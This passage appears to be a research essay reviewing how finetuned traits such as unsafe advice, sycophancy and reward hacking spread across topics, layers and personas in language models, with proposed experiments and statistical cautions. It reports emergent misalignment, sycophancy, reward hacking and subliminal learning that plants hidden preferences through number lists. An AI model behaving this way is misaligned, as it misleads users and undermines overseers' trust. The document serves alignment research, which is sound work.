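The method comes from image classification. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models and found that accuracy on images from a new source often followed a line of this kind. Stopping training early or changing the training settings moved a model along the line. There were exceptions. On tumour images from an unfamiliar hospital, for example, models with 95% accuracy on familiar images scored from about 50% to 95%. The bell curve may not be essential, since *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) found that a line with one bend fitted image classifiers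 almost exactly as well.

### How well the line predicts

Mukherjee and colleagues used five models with 7 to 14 billion weights: Llama-3, OLMo-3, Falcon Mamba (which is not a transformer) and two sizes of Qwen2.5. They trained the models to give unsafe advice about either medicine or extreme sports, then tested them on the other topic and on cooking, cybersecurity, DIY and social life. In a second set of experiments, they trained models to be sycophantic on legal or medical questions and also tested them on finance, security and sport. To vary how much the models learned, they changed the learning rate over six orders of magnitude. For the larger Qwen model, they also varied the amount of data, the number of passes through it and other settings.

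In the main analysis, which pooled all five models, the line explained at least 90% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.9) in each of 14 pairs of topics. This test is fairly easy to pass, because the learning rates ranged from too low to teach anything to high enough to teach the trait thoroughly. Over such a wide range, any two measures that rise with training will be strongly correlated.

A harder test is to fit the line to four models and predict the fifth. In this test, the median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the fifth model's average. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both traits. These predictions are accurate enough to warn a developer that a habit has probably spread, but not to rule out spread.

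Seven of the 50 predictions for unsafe advice had an R² below zero. OLMo was the main outlier. When it learned from sports advice, its slope for medical questions was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models. Its R² for sports and cooking was the lowest of all, at −6.81, although the error was only 14.3 points. OLMo's cooking rate hardly changed between runs, so there was little variation to predict.

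The rates also depend on the judge. The study's main judge rated 25.4% of some 547,000 medical and DIY answers as unsafe, while only 4.3% counted as unsafe under the stricter rubric from the original emergent misalignment experiment. The slopes were similar under both, so the linear trend doesn't seem to be caused by the choice of judge. But much of what it tracks is probably careless advice, which is far less extreme than wanting AI to enslave humanity.

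### Training only some of the layers

Most of the usual training choices had little effect on the slope. In the larger Qwen model, changing the adapter's rank or the strength of weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small) changed the slope by at most 0.13. Changing the learning rate or training time mainly moved models along the line. A developer can therefore reduce the spread of unsafe advice by adjusting these settings, but mostly because the model learns less of that advice.

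Training only three consecutive layers did change the slope. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the last three layers of the larger Qwen model, the slope for unsafe advice was lower than when they trained the whole model in all ten pairs of topics, by a median of 0.28. Across the five models, training the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the first three in 48 of 50 comparisons, and the slope was generally lower when the trained layers were deeper. OLMo's slope from medicine to sports was 1.15 when they trained the first three layers, 0.82 when they trained the whole model and 0.69 when they trained the last three.

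Because slopes alone can mislead, they also compared actual rates. They paired 302 runs that trained the first three layers with 302 that trained the last three, choosing pairs whose in-domain rates were within two percentage points of each other. Across all pairs, training the last layers instead of the first lowered the out-of-domain rate by a median of only 2 points. Where both runs had in-domain rates of at least 50%, the median reduction was 28 points, and training the last layers gave less spread in 94% of these pairs. This is strong evidence that the effect is real at high rates, although about three-quarters of all the pairs came from one model.

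Training late layers may confine useful learning too. The same study trained the larger Qwen model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and tested it on other kinds of text and in other languages. The slope was again lower when later layers were trained. So training only late layers may not help much if the developer wants a skill to spread but not a habit.

Early layers do not always matter most either. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found that the best layers to finetune depended on how the new data differed from the old. Earlier work on subliminal learning in text models suggested that training the first layer alone was enough to pass on a preference. But when *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tried this in a small model that also processes images, the preference for the target animal fell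 by 2.6 points.

Subliminal learning also responds differently to adapter rank and weight penalties. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) finetuned models on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats. The finetuned model named cats as its favourite animal 3% of the time after full finetuning and 87% with a rank-1 adapter. Penalising the size of the weight changes also strengthened the preference. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the effect fell steadily as rank increased, which corrects Nief and colleagues' finding that it rises and then falls.

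This needn't conflict with the stable slopes for unsafe advice, because a list of numbers has no in-domain rate of liking cats to hold constant. A model can also fit the lists in many ways unrelated to cats, whereas it can hardly learn to reproduce openly unsafe advice without becoming more inclined to give it. Feng and colleagues suggest that the constraints favour simpler solutions that express the preference for cats.

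### Sycophancy and steering

For sycophancy, training the first or last three layers gave roughly the same line, with nearly equal rates inside and outside the training domain. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that sycophancy generalises more easily than unsafe advice. A simpler explanation may be that the requests share a pattern. In both of their published examples, the user gives a name and then says "I believe that", followed by something false. If most of the requests look like this, the model can learn to agree whenever it sees that pattern, and a change from law to medicine makes little difference.

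Su and colleagues provide some separate evidence that traits differ. Their models showed sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts more strongly across topics than they showed evil. However, chat models have usually had more training against evil than against flattery, so the difference may reflect that earlier training as much as how readily each trait spreads.

Steering with a trait direction did not reproduce the effect of depth. Mukherjee and colleagues steered the larger Qwen model at different strengths and fitted a line for each layer, but the slopes were noisy and showed no consistent trend. The layers where steering most easily produces unsafe advice are therefore not necessarily those where training spreads it furthest.

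One possible reason is that steering adds the same vector whatever the prompt, while the effect of a weight change depends on how similar the new prompt's activations are to those from training. If late layers represent medicine and DIY more differently than early layers do, weight changes in late layers would carry over less from one to the other. Zhang and colleagues found that test prompts whose activations overlapped more with those of the training prompts tended to change in more similar ways after finetuning. But they looked only at the final layer's output, so their result doesn't show whether the overlap falls with depth.

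### Does early stopping break the line?

Schreiber and Goldstein found that models could learn 93% of an insecure coding task, on average, before they became measurably misaligned. This looks incompatible with a fixed line, on which learning more of the trait always brings more spread. Because the task was to write insecure code, progress on it is close to an in-domain rate of the bad behaviour. That makes the conflict hard to resolve by treating task performance as a skill separate from the trait.

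The scale explains part of the difference. Schreiber and Goldstein measured progress relative to where each run ended up:

task progress = (initial security − current security) / (initial security − final security)

A model that goes from 0% to 98% insecure code has made 93% of its progress when it reaches 91%, but on the probit scale it still has to rise from 1.35 to 2.05. Suppose that, on this scale, the misalignment rate on general questions rises linearly with the insecure code rate, with a slope of 0.63 and an intercept of −3, which is low because these questions are so far from coding. The misalignment rate would then be 1.6% at the earlier checkpoint and 4.4% at the end. In a test with 720 answers, that is about 11 misaligned answers compared with 32, and 11 could easily pass as normal. Stopping early would also be a good tradeoff, since it would remove almost two-thirds of the misalignment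 for a loss of 7 percentage points in task performance, even though the same linear relationship held throughout training.

This can't explain everything. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 had made 100% of its task progress by the last safe checkpoint, yet became badly misaligned afterwards. The coding score had reached its ceiling, so some further learning may not have shown up. But task progress had an average correlation of only 0.07 with alignment, compared with 0.62 for truthfulness, and the correlation with alignment should have been higher if the two were closely linked.

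The distance between training and test contexts probably matters more. Mukherjee and colleagues changed the topic but mostly kept to advice, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein trained on code and tested with unfinished sentences such as "When my existence is threatened, I would". Misalignment spreads more easily across topics than across tasks, although Askin and colleagues found that it spreads readily between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both tell the user what to do. The early misalignment in Schreiber and Goldstein's medical runs is also much closer to what the line would predict. Early stopping therefore looks most useful when the training and test contexts are very different, and least useful when they are similar kinds of advice.

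### Why different models might share a line

A very simple model can produce a common line. Suppose training raises one quantity, m, which is the model's overall inclination to give unsafe advice, and each question has a threshold of m above which the answer becomes unsafe. If the thresholds in a topic follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the unsafe rate is Φ((m − μ)/σ). Combining the formulas for two topics removes m and leaves a straight line with

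slope = σ in the training topic / σ in the test topic

The slope depends only on the questions, so models with similar thresholds would share it. This fits the persona accounts, in which one trait affects answers everywhere. Miller and colleagues prove a related result for simple classifiers, where the slope depends on how the new data change the separation between two classes relative to the noise. But if training changes only m, it shouldn't matter which layers learn, and it does matter for unsafe advice.

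Gradient overlap better explains the effect of the layers. If the relative overlap between two topics stays constant during training, the scores follow a straight line in log-odds whose slope is the overlap. Log-odds and probits are nearly proportional over most of their range, so they are hard to distinguish with these data. The tangent kernel is a sum over all the trained weights, so training only three layers leaves only their part of the sum, which can change the slope. The slope can exceed 1, as it did for OLMo, if the test topic has larger gradients than the training topic.

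Gradient overlap doesn't explain why Qwen, Llama and a non-transformer model have similar overlaps. Paulo and colleagues found that the most influential training examples differed considerably between models. Those differences may average out over a whole topic, or the models may have learned similar relationships between topics from similar text.

Many of the slopes for unsafe advice lie between 0.4 and 0.8, which also fits poorly with the idea that training produces either a broad rule or a narrow one. A model that had learned to give bad advice everywhere should give it at similar rates in every topic, and one that had learned to give it only in medicine should show almost no change elsewhere. The intermediate slopes look more like a mixture of the two, or a single change that weakens with distance from the training topic.

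## Experiments that could tell the accounts apart

Many of the results so far fit more than one account of why behaviours spread. The table gives the predictions of five accounts for experiments that would separate them, and the last column gives the quantity that each would use to forecast spread to a new persona. Nobody seems to have run any of these experiments in full, and some entries commit an account to more than its supporters have said. (*Concrete research ideas on AI personas*, a list of proposed projects from February 2026, covers some neighbouring ground.)

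| Account | Same answers, different implied speaker | Train under a distant persona, test its neighbours | Reverse which traits go together in pretraining | Move the default persona | Forecasts from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient overlap | No difference if overlaps match | Spread wherever overlap is high | Spread reverses if the overlap does | Changes only where overlap changes | Relative overlap between the two prompts |
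| Simplicity | No difference if both prompts are equally easy to detect | Spread if one simple condition covers them all | No change, unless simplicity depends on the pretrained model | No change, with the same exception | Extra complexity of confining the behaviour |
| Persona selection | More spread of a trait that the answers imply | Spread to similar characters | Spread reverses | Unclear | What the answers imply about character, and how alike the characters are |
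| Prompt distance | No difference | Spread that fades with distance | No change if distances stay the same | No change between prompts that stay put | Distance between the two prompts |
| Default-persona hierarchy | No difference | Little spread | Unclear | Broad spread from prompts near the new default | Training prompt's distance from the default |

Some of these accounts are compatible. Persona selection may explain the sizes of the gradient overlaps, and prompt distance approximates one part of each overlap. A result that favours persona selection therefore counts against the gradient overlap account only if the experimenters measured the overlaps and found that they predicted a different result.

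The accounts also share some predictions. Testing the neighbours of a distant persona can distinguish the hierarchy account from most of the others, but it can't tell those others apart. Reversing the traits could distinguish persona selection from prompt distance, but gradient overlap may well predict the same result as persona selection.

### The same answers from different speakers

According to persona selection, a behaviour spreads when it is evidence of a certain kind of speaker. A direct test would keep the finetuning answers the same but change what they imply about the speaker.

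*Story Imprinting* came close in an experiment on preferences. Its stories showed one person helping another with spreadsheets or giving them emotional support. The experimenters kept the dialogue fixed but varied the narration, using body language to suggest which kind of task the helper liked. They finetuned Kimi-K2.6, an open model, on the stories and asked it to choose between tasks.

| Training stories | Chose spreadsheets over emotional support | Chose logic puzzles over finding comforting media |
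|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral narration | 43% | 36% |
| Helper seems to like spreadsheets and dislike emotional support | 66% | 61% |
| Helper seems to dislike spreadsheets and like emotional support | 16% | 32% |

The model learned a preference that no character had stated, and extended it to tasks that weren't in the stories. This is good evidence that a model can learn from what a text implies about someone. But the model was learning to write the narration as well as the dialogue, so the training text differed between conditions, and the gradients would have differed too.

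A stricter test would put the difference in the system prompt, which the model receives as input but isn't trained to produce. Tan and colleagues gave meaning to otherwise uninformative prompts by training Qwen2.5-7B to answer in capitals under "You are Alice." and in Spanish under "You are Bob." They then used each prompt as an inoculation while finetuning the model on capitalised Spanish. "You are Bob." reduced the Spanish about as much as a direct instruction to speak it, while "You are Alice." had a weaker effect on the capitals.

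Experimenters could use the same method to create two fictional advice firms, Alder and Birch. Earlier training would teach the model that one adviser in ten at each firm gives bad advice, out of carelessness at Alder and out of spite at Birch. They would then finetune copies of the model on identical bad advice, using either "You work for Alder." or "You work for Birch."

Bad advice is equally common at both firms, so it should be about equally surprising under both prompts and create similar training pressure. If the bad advisers give bad advice 90% of the time and the others 1%, a single bad answer raises the probability that the speaker is a bad adviser from 10% to 91% at either firm, but it suggests spite only at Birch.

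The main measure would be the rate of spiteful answers to unrelated questions, with no system prompt and under other personas. The experiment needs several controls:

- Half of the models should learn the firms' descriptions the other way round, in case one name is easier to learn from. *Story Imprinting* swapped its characters' quirks for the same reason.
- The experimenters should check that each model has learned what the firm names imply, since the weaker result for Alice shows that such training doesn't always work equally well.
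- The loss on the bad advice should start out equal under the two prompts.
- The gradient overlaps and activation distances between the training examples and the test questions should also match. This probably means creating many firms and keeping the best-matched pairs.

If training under the Birch prompt produced more spite, that would favour persona selection, provided the effect followed the description when the names were swapped. Equal rates of spite would favour the accounts based on overlap or distance. The experimenters would also have to measure overlap during training, because two prompts that match at the start may not match after a few hundred steps.

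Matching the overlaps might be impossible, because once a model has learned that bad advice at Birch comes from spite, the gradients for that advice may necessarily overlap more with those for spiteful answers. In that case, persona selection and gradient overlap would describe the same mechanism, and developers could measure it before finetuning.

### Near neighbours of a distant persona

Zhao and colleagues' narrowness measure could miss a behaviour that spreads from a distant persona only to a few close neighbours. Their 0.4% average for goblins trained under other prompts covers 15 prompts, so no single prompt can be above 6%, and none can have been strongly affected. But none of the training prompts was a reworded version of a distant persona or was otherwise chosen to be close to one.

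A better test would train the goblin habit under a distant persona, such as Zhao and colleagues' echo of extinct societies, and include test prompts at different distances from it:

- the same persona in different words
- a similar character, such as the ghost of a lost city
- an archivist who catalogues extinct societies, which shares some of the words but not the character
- unrelated personas that are as far from the echo as the default is
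- the default itself

Starting rates will differ between personas, so the measure should be the change in log-odds. After repeating this with several distant training personas, the experimenters could fit

change in log-odds = a + b × distance(training, test) + c × distance(training, default)

The prompt-distance account predicts that b is negative and c is close to zero, while the hierarchy predicts the reverse. The estimate of c depends mainly on the number of training personas, because adding test prompts doesn't change a training persona's distance from the default.

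If goblins spread to the ghost and became less common with distance, the simplest version of the hierarchy would be wrong. Its defenders could add a middle level that ghostly personas share, but a hierarchy with enough levels would be hard to distinguish from an account based on distance. If goblins spread to the archivist but not the ghost, the wording of the prompt would probably matter more than the character, as Nief and colleagues found with the name "Qwen".

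A version of this test would take little extra work, because Zhao and colleagues have already finetuned a model to bring the echo's answers closer to the amnesiac's. They then trained the target behaviours under the playful mentor. Training the goblin habit under the echo instead, and testing under the amnesiac, would show whether a habit spreads between two non-default personas that have been made more alike.

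### Reversing which traits go together

*A Case for Model Persona Research* proposes that personas are bundles of traits that occur together in pretraining data. If so, changing which traits occur together in that data should change which traits spread together after finetuning. Ordinary text presumably links careless advice with other bad traits, so an experiment could pretrain a small model on synthetic text that links careless advice with good traits instead.

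Suppose half of the characters in the synthetic text are careless and half are cruel. In the first version of the text, 90% of the careless characters are cruel. In the second, only 10% are, and in the third, the two traits are unrelated. The experimenters pretrain several models on each version, then introduce a new character about whom the text reveals neither trait. They finetune each model to make this character careless and measure how often the character is cruel.

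If finetuning works like conditioning, cruelty should move from 50% towards 90% in the first version and towards 10% in the second, and stay near 50% in the third. A fixed measure of simplicity gives no reason to expect the direction to change between versions, because the rules are equally simple in all three. Prompt distance gives no reason either, as long as the requests and the distances between them stay the same. Gradient overlap would make the same prediction as persona selection if the overlap between careless and cruel answers changed sign between versions, which the experimenters could check before finetuning. As a further control, they could finetune the character to be careful, which should move cruelty in the opposite direction.

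Experiments of about this size already exist. *LECAT* (2026) trained a GPT-2 with 68 million weights from scratch on simple children's stories, mixed with text that gave invented categories certain features, such as "valins" being poor. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) stayed closer to ordinary language models by continuing the pretraining of Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B, with an invented family tree of concepts in about 2% to 4% of the tokens. Both taught facts about categories rather than ways of behaving, so they show only that the pretraining is practical.

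### A partial test in an artificial world

The closest existing result comes from a May 2026 experiment by Askin and colleagues, which used an artificial world with two valid versions of each answer. The world had 64 hidden "steps", each with a small grammar that could express it as several different token strings. Each of the eight subject areas consisted of 16 steps and rules for which step could follow which. Pairing the subject areas with 12 tasks gave 96 combinations.

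Each prompt named a task and then listed three to six steps. The model received only the tokens, so it had to infer which strings expressed the same step. In the easiest task, the model had to repeat the last step in version 1 and the first step in version 2. In the hardest, it had to repeat every step that belonged to one of two hidden groups, and the version determined which group.

They pretrained four copies of GPT-2 small from scratch for 15,000 steps each, with version 2 making up 32.5%, 55%, 77.5% or 100% of the examples. They then trained each model for 3,000 steps to use version 1 in every combination. Finally, they finetuned each model for eight steps on version 2 in a single combination, separately for the easiest and hardest tasks. Relative spread is the rate of version 2 in the other combinations divided by its rate in the finetuned one.

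| Task used in the final finetuning | Share of version 2 in pretraining | Version 2 in other combinations | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 32.5% to 100% | 15–18% throughout | 0.27–0.31 throughout |
| Hardest | 32.5% | about 7% | about 0.20 |
| Hardest | 100% | about 15% | about 0.37 |

For the hardest task, these figures imply that the rate in the finetuned combination rose only from about 35% to 40%, so stronger learning in that combination can't explain why the rate doubled elsewhere. Askin and colleagues suggest that exposure to version 2 helps the model build the internal representations needed for the behaviour to spread, at least for tasks that are hard to learn.

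The evidence for this is weak because each condition had only one pretrained model. Even if the four results for the hardest task increased in order, chance alone would produce that order 1 time in 24, and would produce it for at least one of two unrelated tasks about 1 time in 12. The 100% condition is also unusual because its model had never seen version 1 before the second stage, so the final finetuning may just have restored its earlier behaviour.

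It is also unclear whether the study's rates exclude version 2 answers that the models already gave before the final finetuning. The easiest task provides a partial check, because both tasks started from the same four models. If such answers had become more common with more version 2 in pretraining, they should have raised the rates for both tasks, but the rate for the easiest task stayed flat.

The experiment changed how common version 2 was, but not which behaviours went together. In pretraining, the version was chosen independently for each example, so no author in the data consistently used version 2, yet the behaviour still spread. In a related test with equal shares of the two versions, finetuning on the first-step rule raised the use of version 2 in the same task by an average of 37 points across subject areas. Use rose by 41 and 34 points in two tasks with related rules, but by at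 most about 5 points in tasks with very different rules. It also rose by 21 to 37 points when the finetuned task was tested in two subject areas absent from the model's training.

This favours an explanation based on shared computations over one based on characters, at least in this world. The second stage trained version 1 everywhere, which could have taught the model a single switch between the versions. If it had, finetuning one task would have flipped the others as well, but for many tasks it hardly did.

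The full experiment could use two variants of the same world. The experimenters would group the pretraining examples into documents, each with a hidden author who always uses the same version of each task. In one variant, authors who use version 2 of task A also use version 2 of task B, while in the other they use version 1 of B. If finetuning on version 2 of A shifted the model's behaviour on B in opposite directions in the two variants, that would be strong evidence that models learn bundles of traits from their pretraining data. Using tasks with unrelated rules would keep shared computations from hiding the effect.

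### Moving the default persona

Zhao and colleagues moved individual personas towards the default. Moving the default would be a better test of whether it has a special role. Experimenters could finetune Qwen3-4B so that, without a system prompt, it answers as the original model does when prompted to be a world-weary noir detective. A penalty on changes under all other prompts would keep the original personas available, including the helpful assistant. The experimenters would then repeat the grid, training a behaviour under each prompt and testing it under every other.

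The most useful comparisons train the model under one assigned persona and test it under another, such as training under the detective prompt and testing under a merchant prompt. The distance between these prompts hasn't changed, so the prompt-distance account predicts the same spread as before. The gradient-overlap account does too, if the measured overlap hasn't changed. The hierarchy account predicts much more spread, because the detective is now the default. It also predicts that habits trained under "You are a helpful assistant" will spread less than before.

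Broad spread might instead stay with the helpful-assistant prompt. That would suggest that broad spread depends on the large amount of earlier training behind the assistant, or on its position among the personas, and not on what the model does without a prompt. Persona selection could accommodate this result if a short round of finetuning didn't replace the Assistant. But it could also accommodate the opposite result, so the table lists it as "Unclear".

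Oh and colleagues found that finetuning can weaken personas in general, so a control group should receive the same amount of training on the model's own ordinary answers. The experiment should also use several new defaults, in case detectives are unusual. The finetuning should use real requests as well as web text, since web text alone may not have changed how Zhao and colleagues' playful mentor answered users.

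### Forecasting before training

The LessWrong critic of persona selection asked for predictions made in advance, and every account should meet that standard. Fifteen personas give 210 ordered pairs of a training prompt and a different test prompt. The experimenters could use ten personas to calibrate the forecasts and hold back five. That gives 90 pairs for calibration and 20 in which both personas are new. The other 100 pairs combine one calibration persona with one new one, so they are an easier test and need a separate score.

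Each account gives one number per pair, calculated from the original model. The same kind of curve, fitted to the calibration pairs, converts these numbers into predicted rates. Overlap and distance are easy to calculate. Persona selection and simplicity are harder, because their supporters would first have to agree on how to measure them.

All the forecasts can use the rate under the training prompt, so that the contest is about how far the behaviour spreads and not how well the model learns it. The baseline uses only that rate. The probit line from Mukherjee and colleagues is a natural form for it, though nobody knows whether pairs of personas follow such a line. The score would be

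skill = 1 − (account's squared error / baseline's squared error)

If the average squared errors were 0.16 and 0.25, the skill would be 0.36. An account with negative skill would do worse than ignoring the personas. The experimenters should also test combinations of accounts. If adding a persona measure to gradient overlap didn't improve the forecasts, the persona measure would contain little extra information about spread, even if it explained well where the overlaps came from.

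The experimenters must choose each predictor before seeing the held-out results, including the layer from which they take activations. Li and colleagues reported the best-correlating layer for each model, which makes distance look more predictive than it would be in a real forecast. If someone tested 40 independent predictors unrelated to spread across 15 prompts, the best would typically reach a correlation of about 0.6, positive or negative. Neighbouring layers are similar, so choosing among them inflates the correlation less, but the effect could still matter.

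Zhao and colleagues were more careful and averaged over a band of middle layers. They justified the band with patching tests on models finetuned for reward hacking, one of the four behaviours in their grid. A new test could reuse their band.

### Repeating the training as well as the questions

Suppose a model gives misaligned answers 30% of the time and the experimenters collect 400 responses. The standard error is

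√(0.30 × 0.70 / 400) = 0.023

or 2.3 percentage points. This measures how precisely they know the rate for that one model, but a second model trained in the same way could have a very different rate. In Zhao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment, the hacking rate under the training prompt had a standard deviation of 7.8 points between runs. With inoculation, the rate with no system prompt had a standard deviation of 17.4 points.

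Independent training runs are therefore the unit of replication. If the underlying rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error of the average is

√[(8² + sampling error²) / number of runs]

| Training runs | Responses per run | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 400 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 400 | 2.6 |

Spreading ten times as many responses over ten models cuts the error by more than two-thirds, whereas collecting them all from one model hardly reduces it. Experimenters would need about a dozen runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point difference between two conditions. That many runs is practical for small models with adapters, but much less so for experiments that repeat the pretraining. Those experiments need a new pretraining run each time, because finetuning one pretrained model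 ten times can't show how much another pretrained model would differ.

The same problem affects the grid, where 210 pairs of personas may come from only 15 trained models. All the tests of one model share the quirks of its training run, so treating the 210 results as independent will greatly understate the uncertainty.

Answers to the same question aren't independent either. Suppose the 400 responses consist of 50 answers to each of eight questions, and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.1. The responses then provide about as much information about other questions as 68 independent responses would, and the standard error rises from 2.3 points to 5.6. Using more questions with fewer answers to each would reduce this error.

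### Judges, broken answers and ignored personas

Most of these experiments rely on a language model to judge the answers, and its mistakes can distort the measured spread. If the judge catches 90% of misaligned answers but also flags 5% of good ones, then

measured rate = 0.90 × true rate + 0.05 × (1 − true rate)

A true rate of 60% under the training prompt is measured as 56%, and a true rate of 2% elsewhere is measured as 6.7%. The gap between them shrinks from 58 points to about 49, so the behaviour looks broader than it is. Experimenters can correct for this if they know the judge's error rates, which requires comparing its labels with human ones.

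The judge's error rates may also differ between contexts. Askin and colleagues had a person label 400 answers, and their judge agreed with 96% of the labels for tutoring but only 88% for summaries. Personas could cause similar differences, for instance if the judge mistook a noir detective's cynicism for misalignment. Human checks should therefore cover every persona. It would also help to include some behaviours that a simple program can count, such as mentions of goblins.

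Incoherent answers also make it unclear which total to use when calculating the misalignment rate. If 100 of 400 answers are nonsense and 90 are coherent but misaligned, the rate is 22.5% of all answers or 30% of the coherent ones. Askin and colleagues left out answers that their judge couldn't score, including refusals. Mukherjee and colleagues discarded an entire test if at least 25% of its answers were degenerate. Either rule is defensible, but leaving out refusals can make a cautious persona look worse, because the rate then covers only the questions it was willing to answer. Reporting the number of answers in each category would let readers calculate either rate.

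Rates of zero also need care, because the probit scale puts them at minus infinity. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid this by replacing k cases out of n with (k + 0.5)/(n + 1). Zero cases out of 400 become −3.02 on the probit scale, and zero out of 4,000 become −3.66. So a test with more answers can appear to show less spread even though neither test found any. Fitting the line directly to the counts would prevent this distortion.

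Finally, a model may ignore its assigned persona. Suppose a finetuned model prompted to act as a pirate stays in character in 70% of its answers, and 5% of those mention goblins. In the other 30% it slips back into its default manner, and 60% of those mention goblins. The overall rate under the pirate prompt is 21.5%, but 18 percentage points of that come from answers where the model dropped the persona, so the overall rate overstates how much the habit has spread to the pirate persona.

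Counting only in-character answers doesn't fully solve this, because finetuning may itself make the model drop the persona. Experimenters should report both rates, and how often the model stayed in character before and after finetuning.
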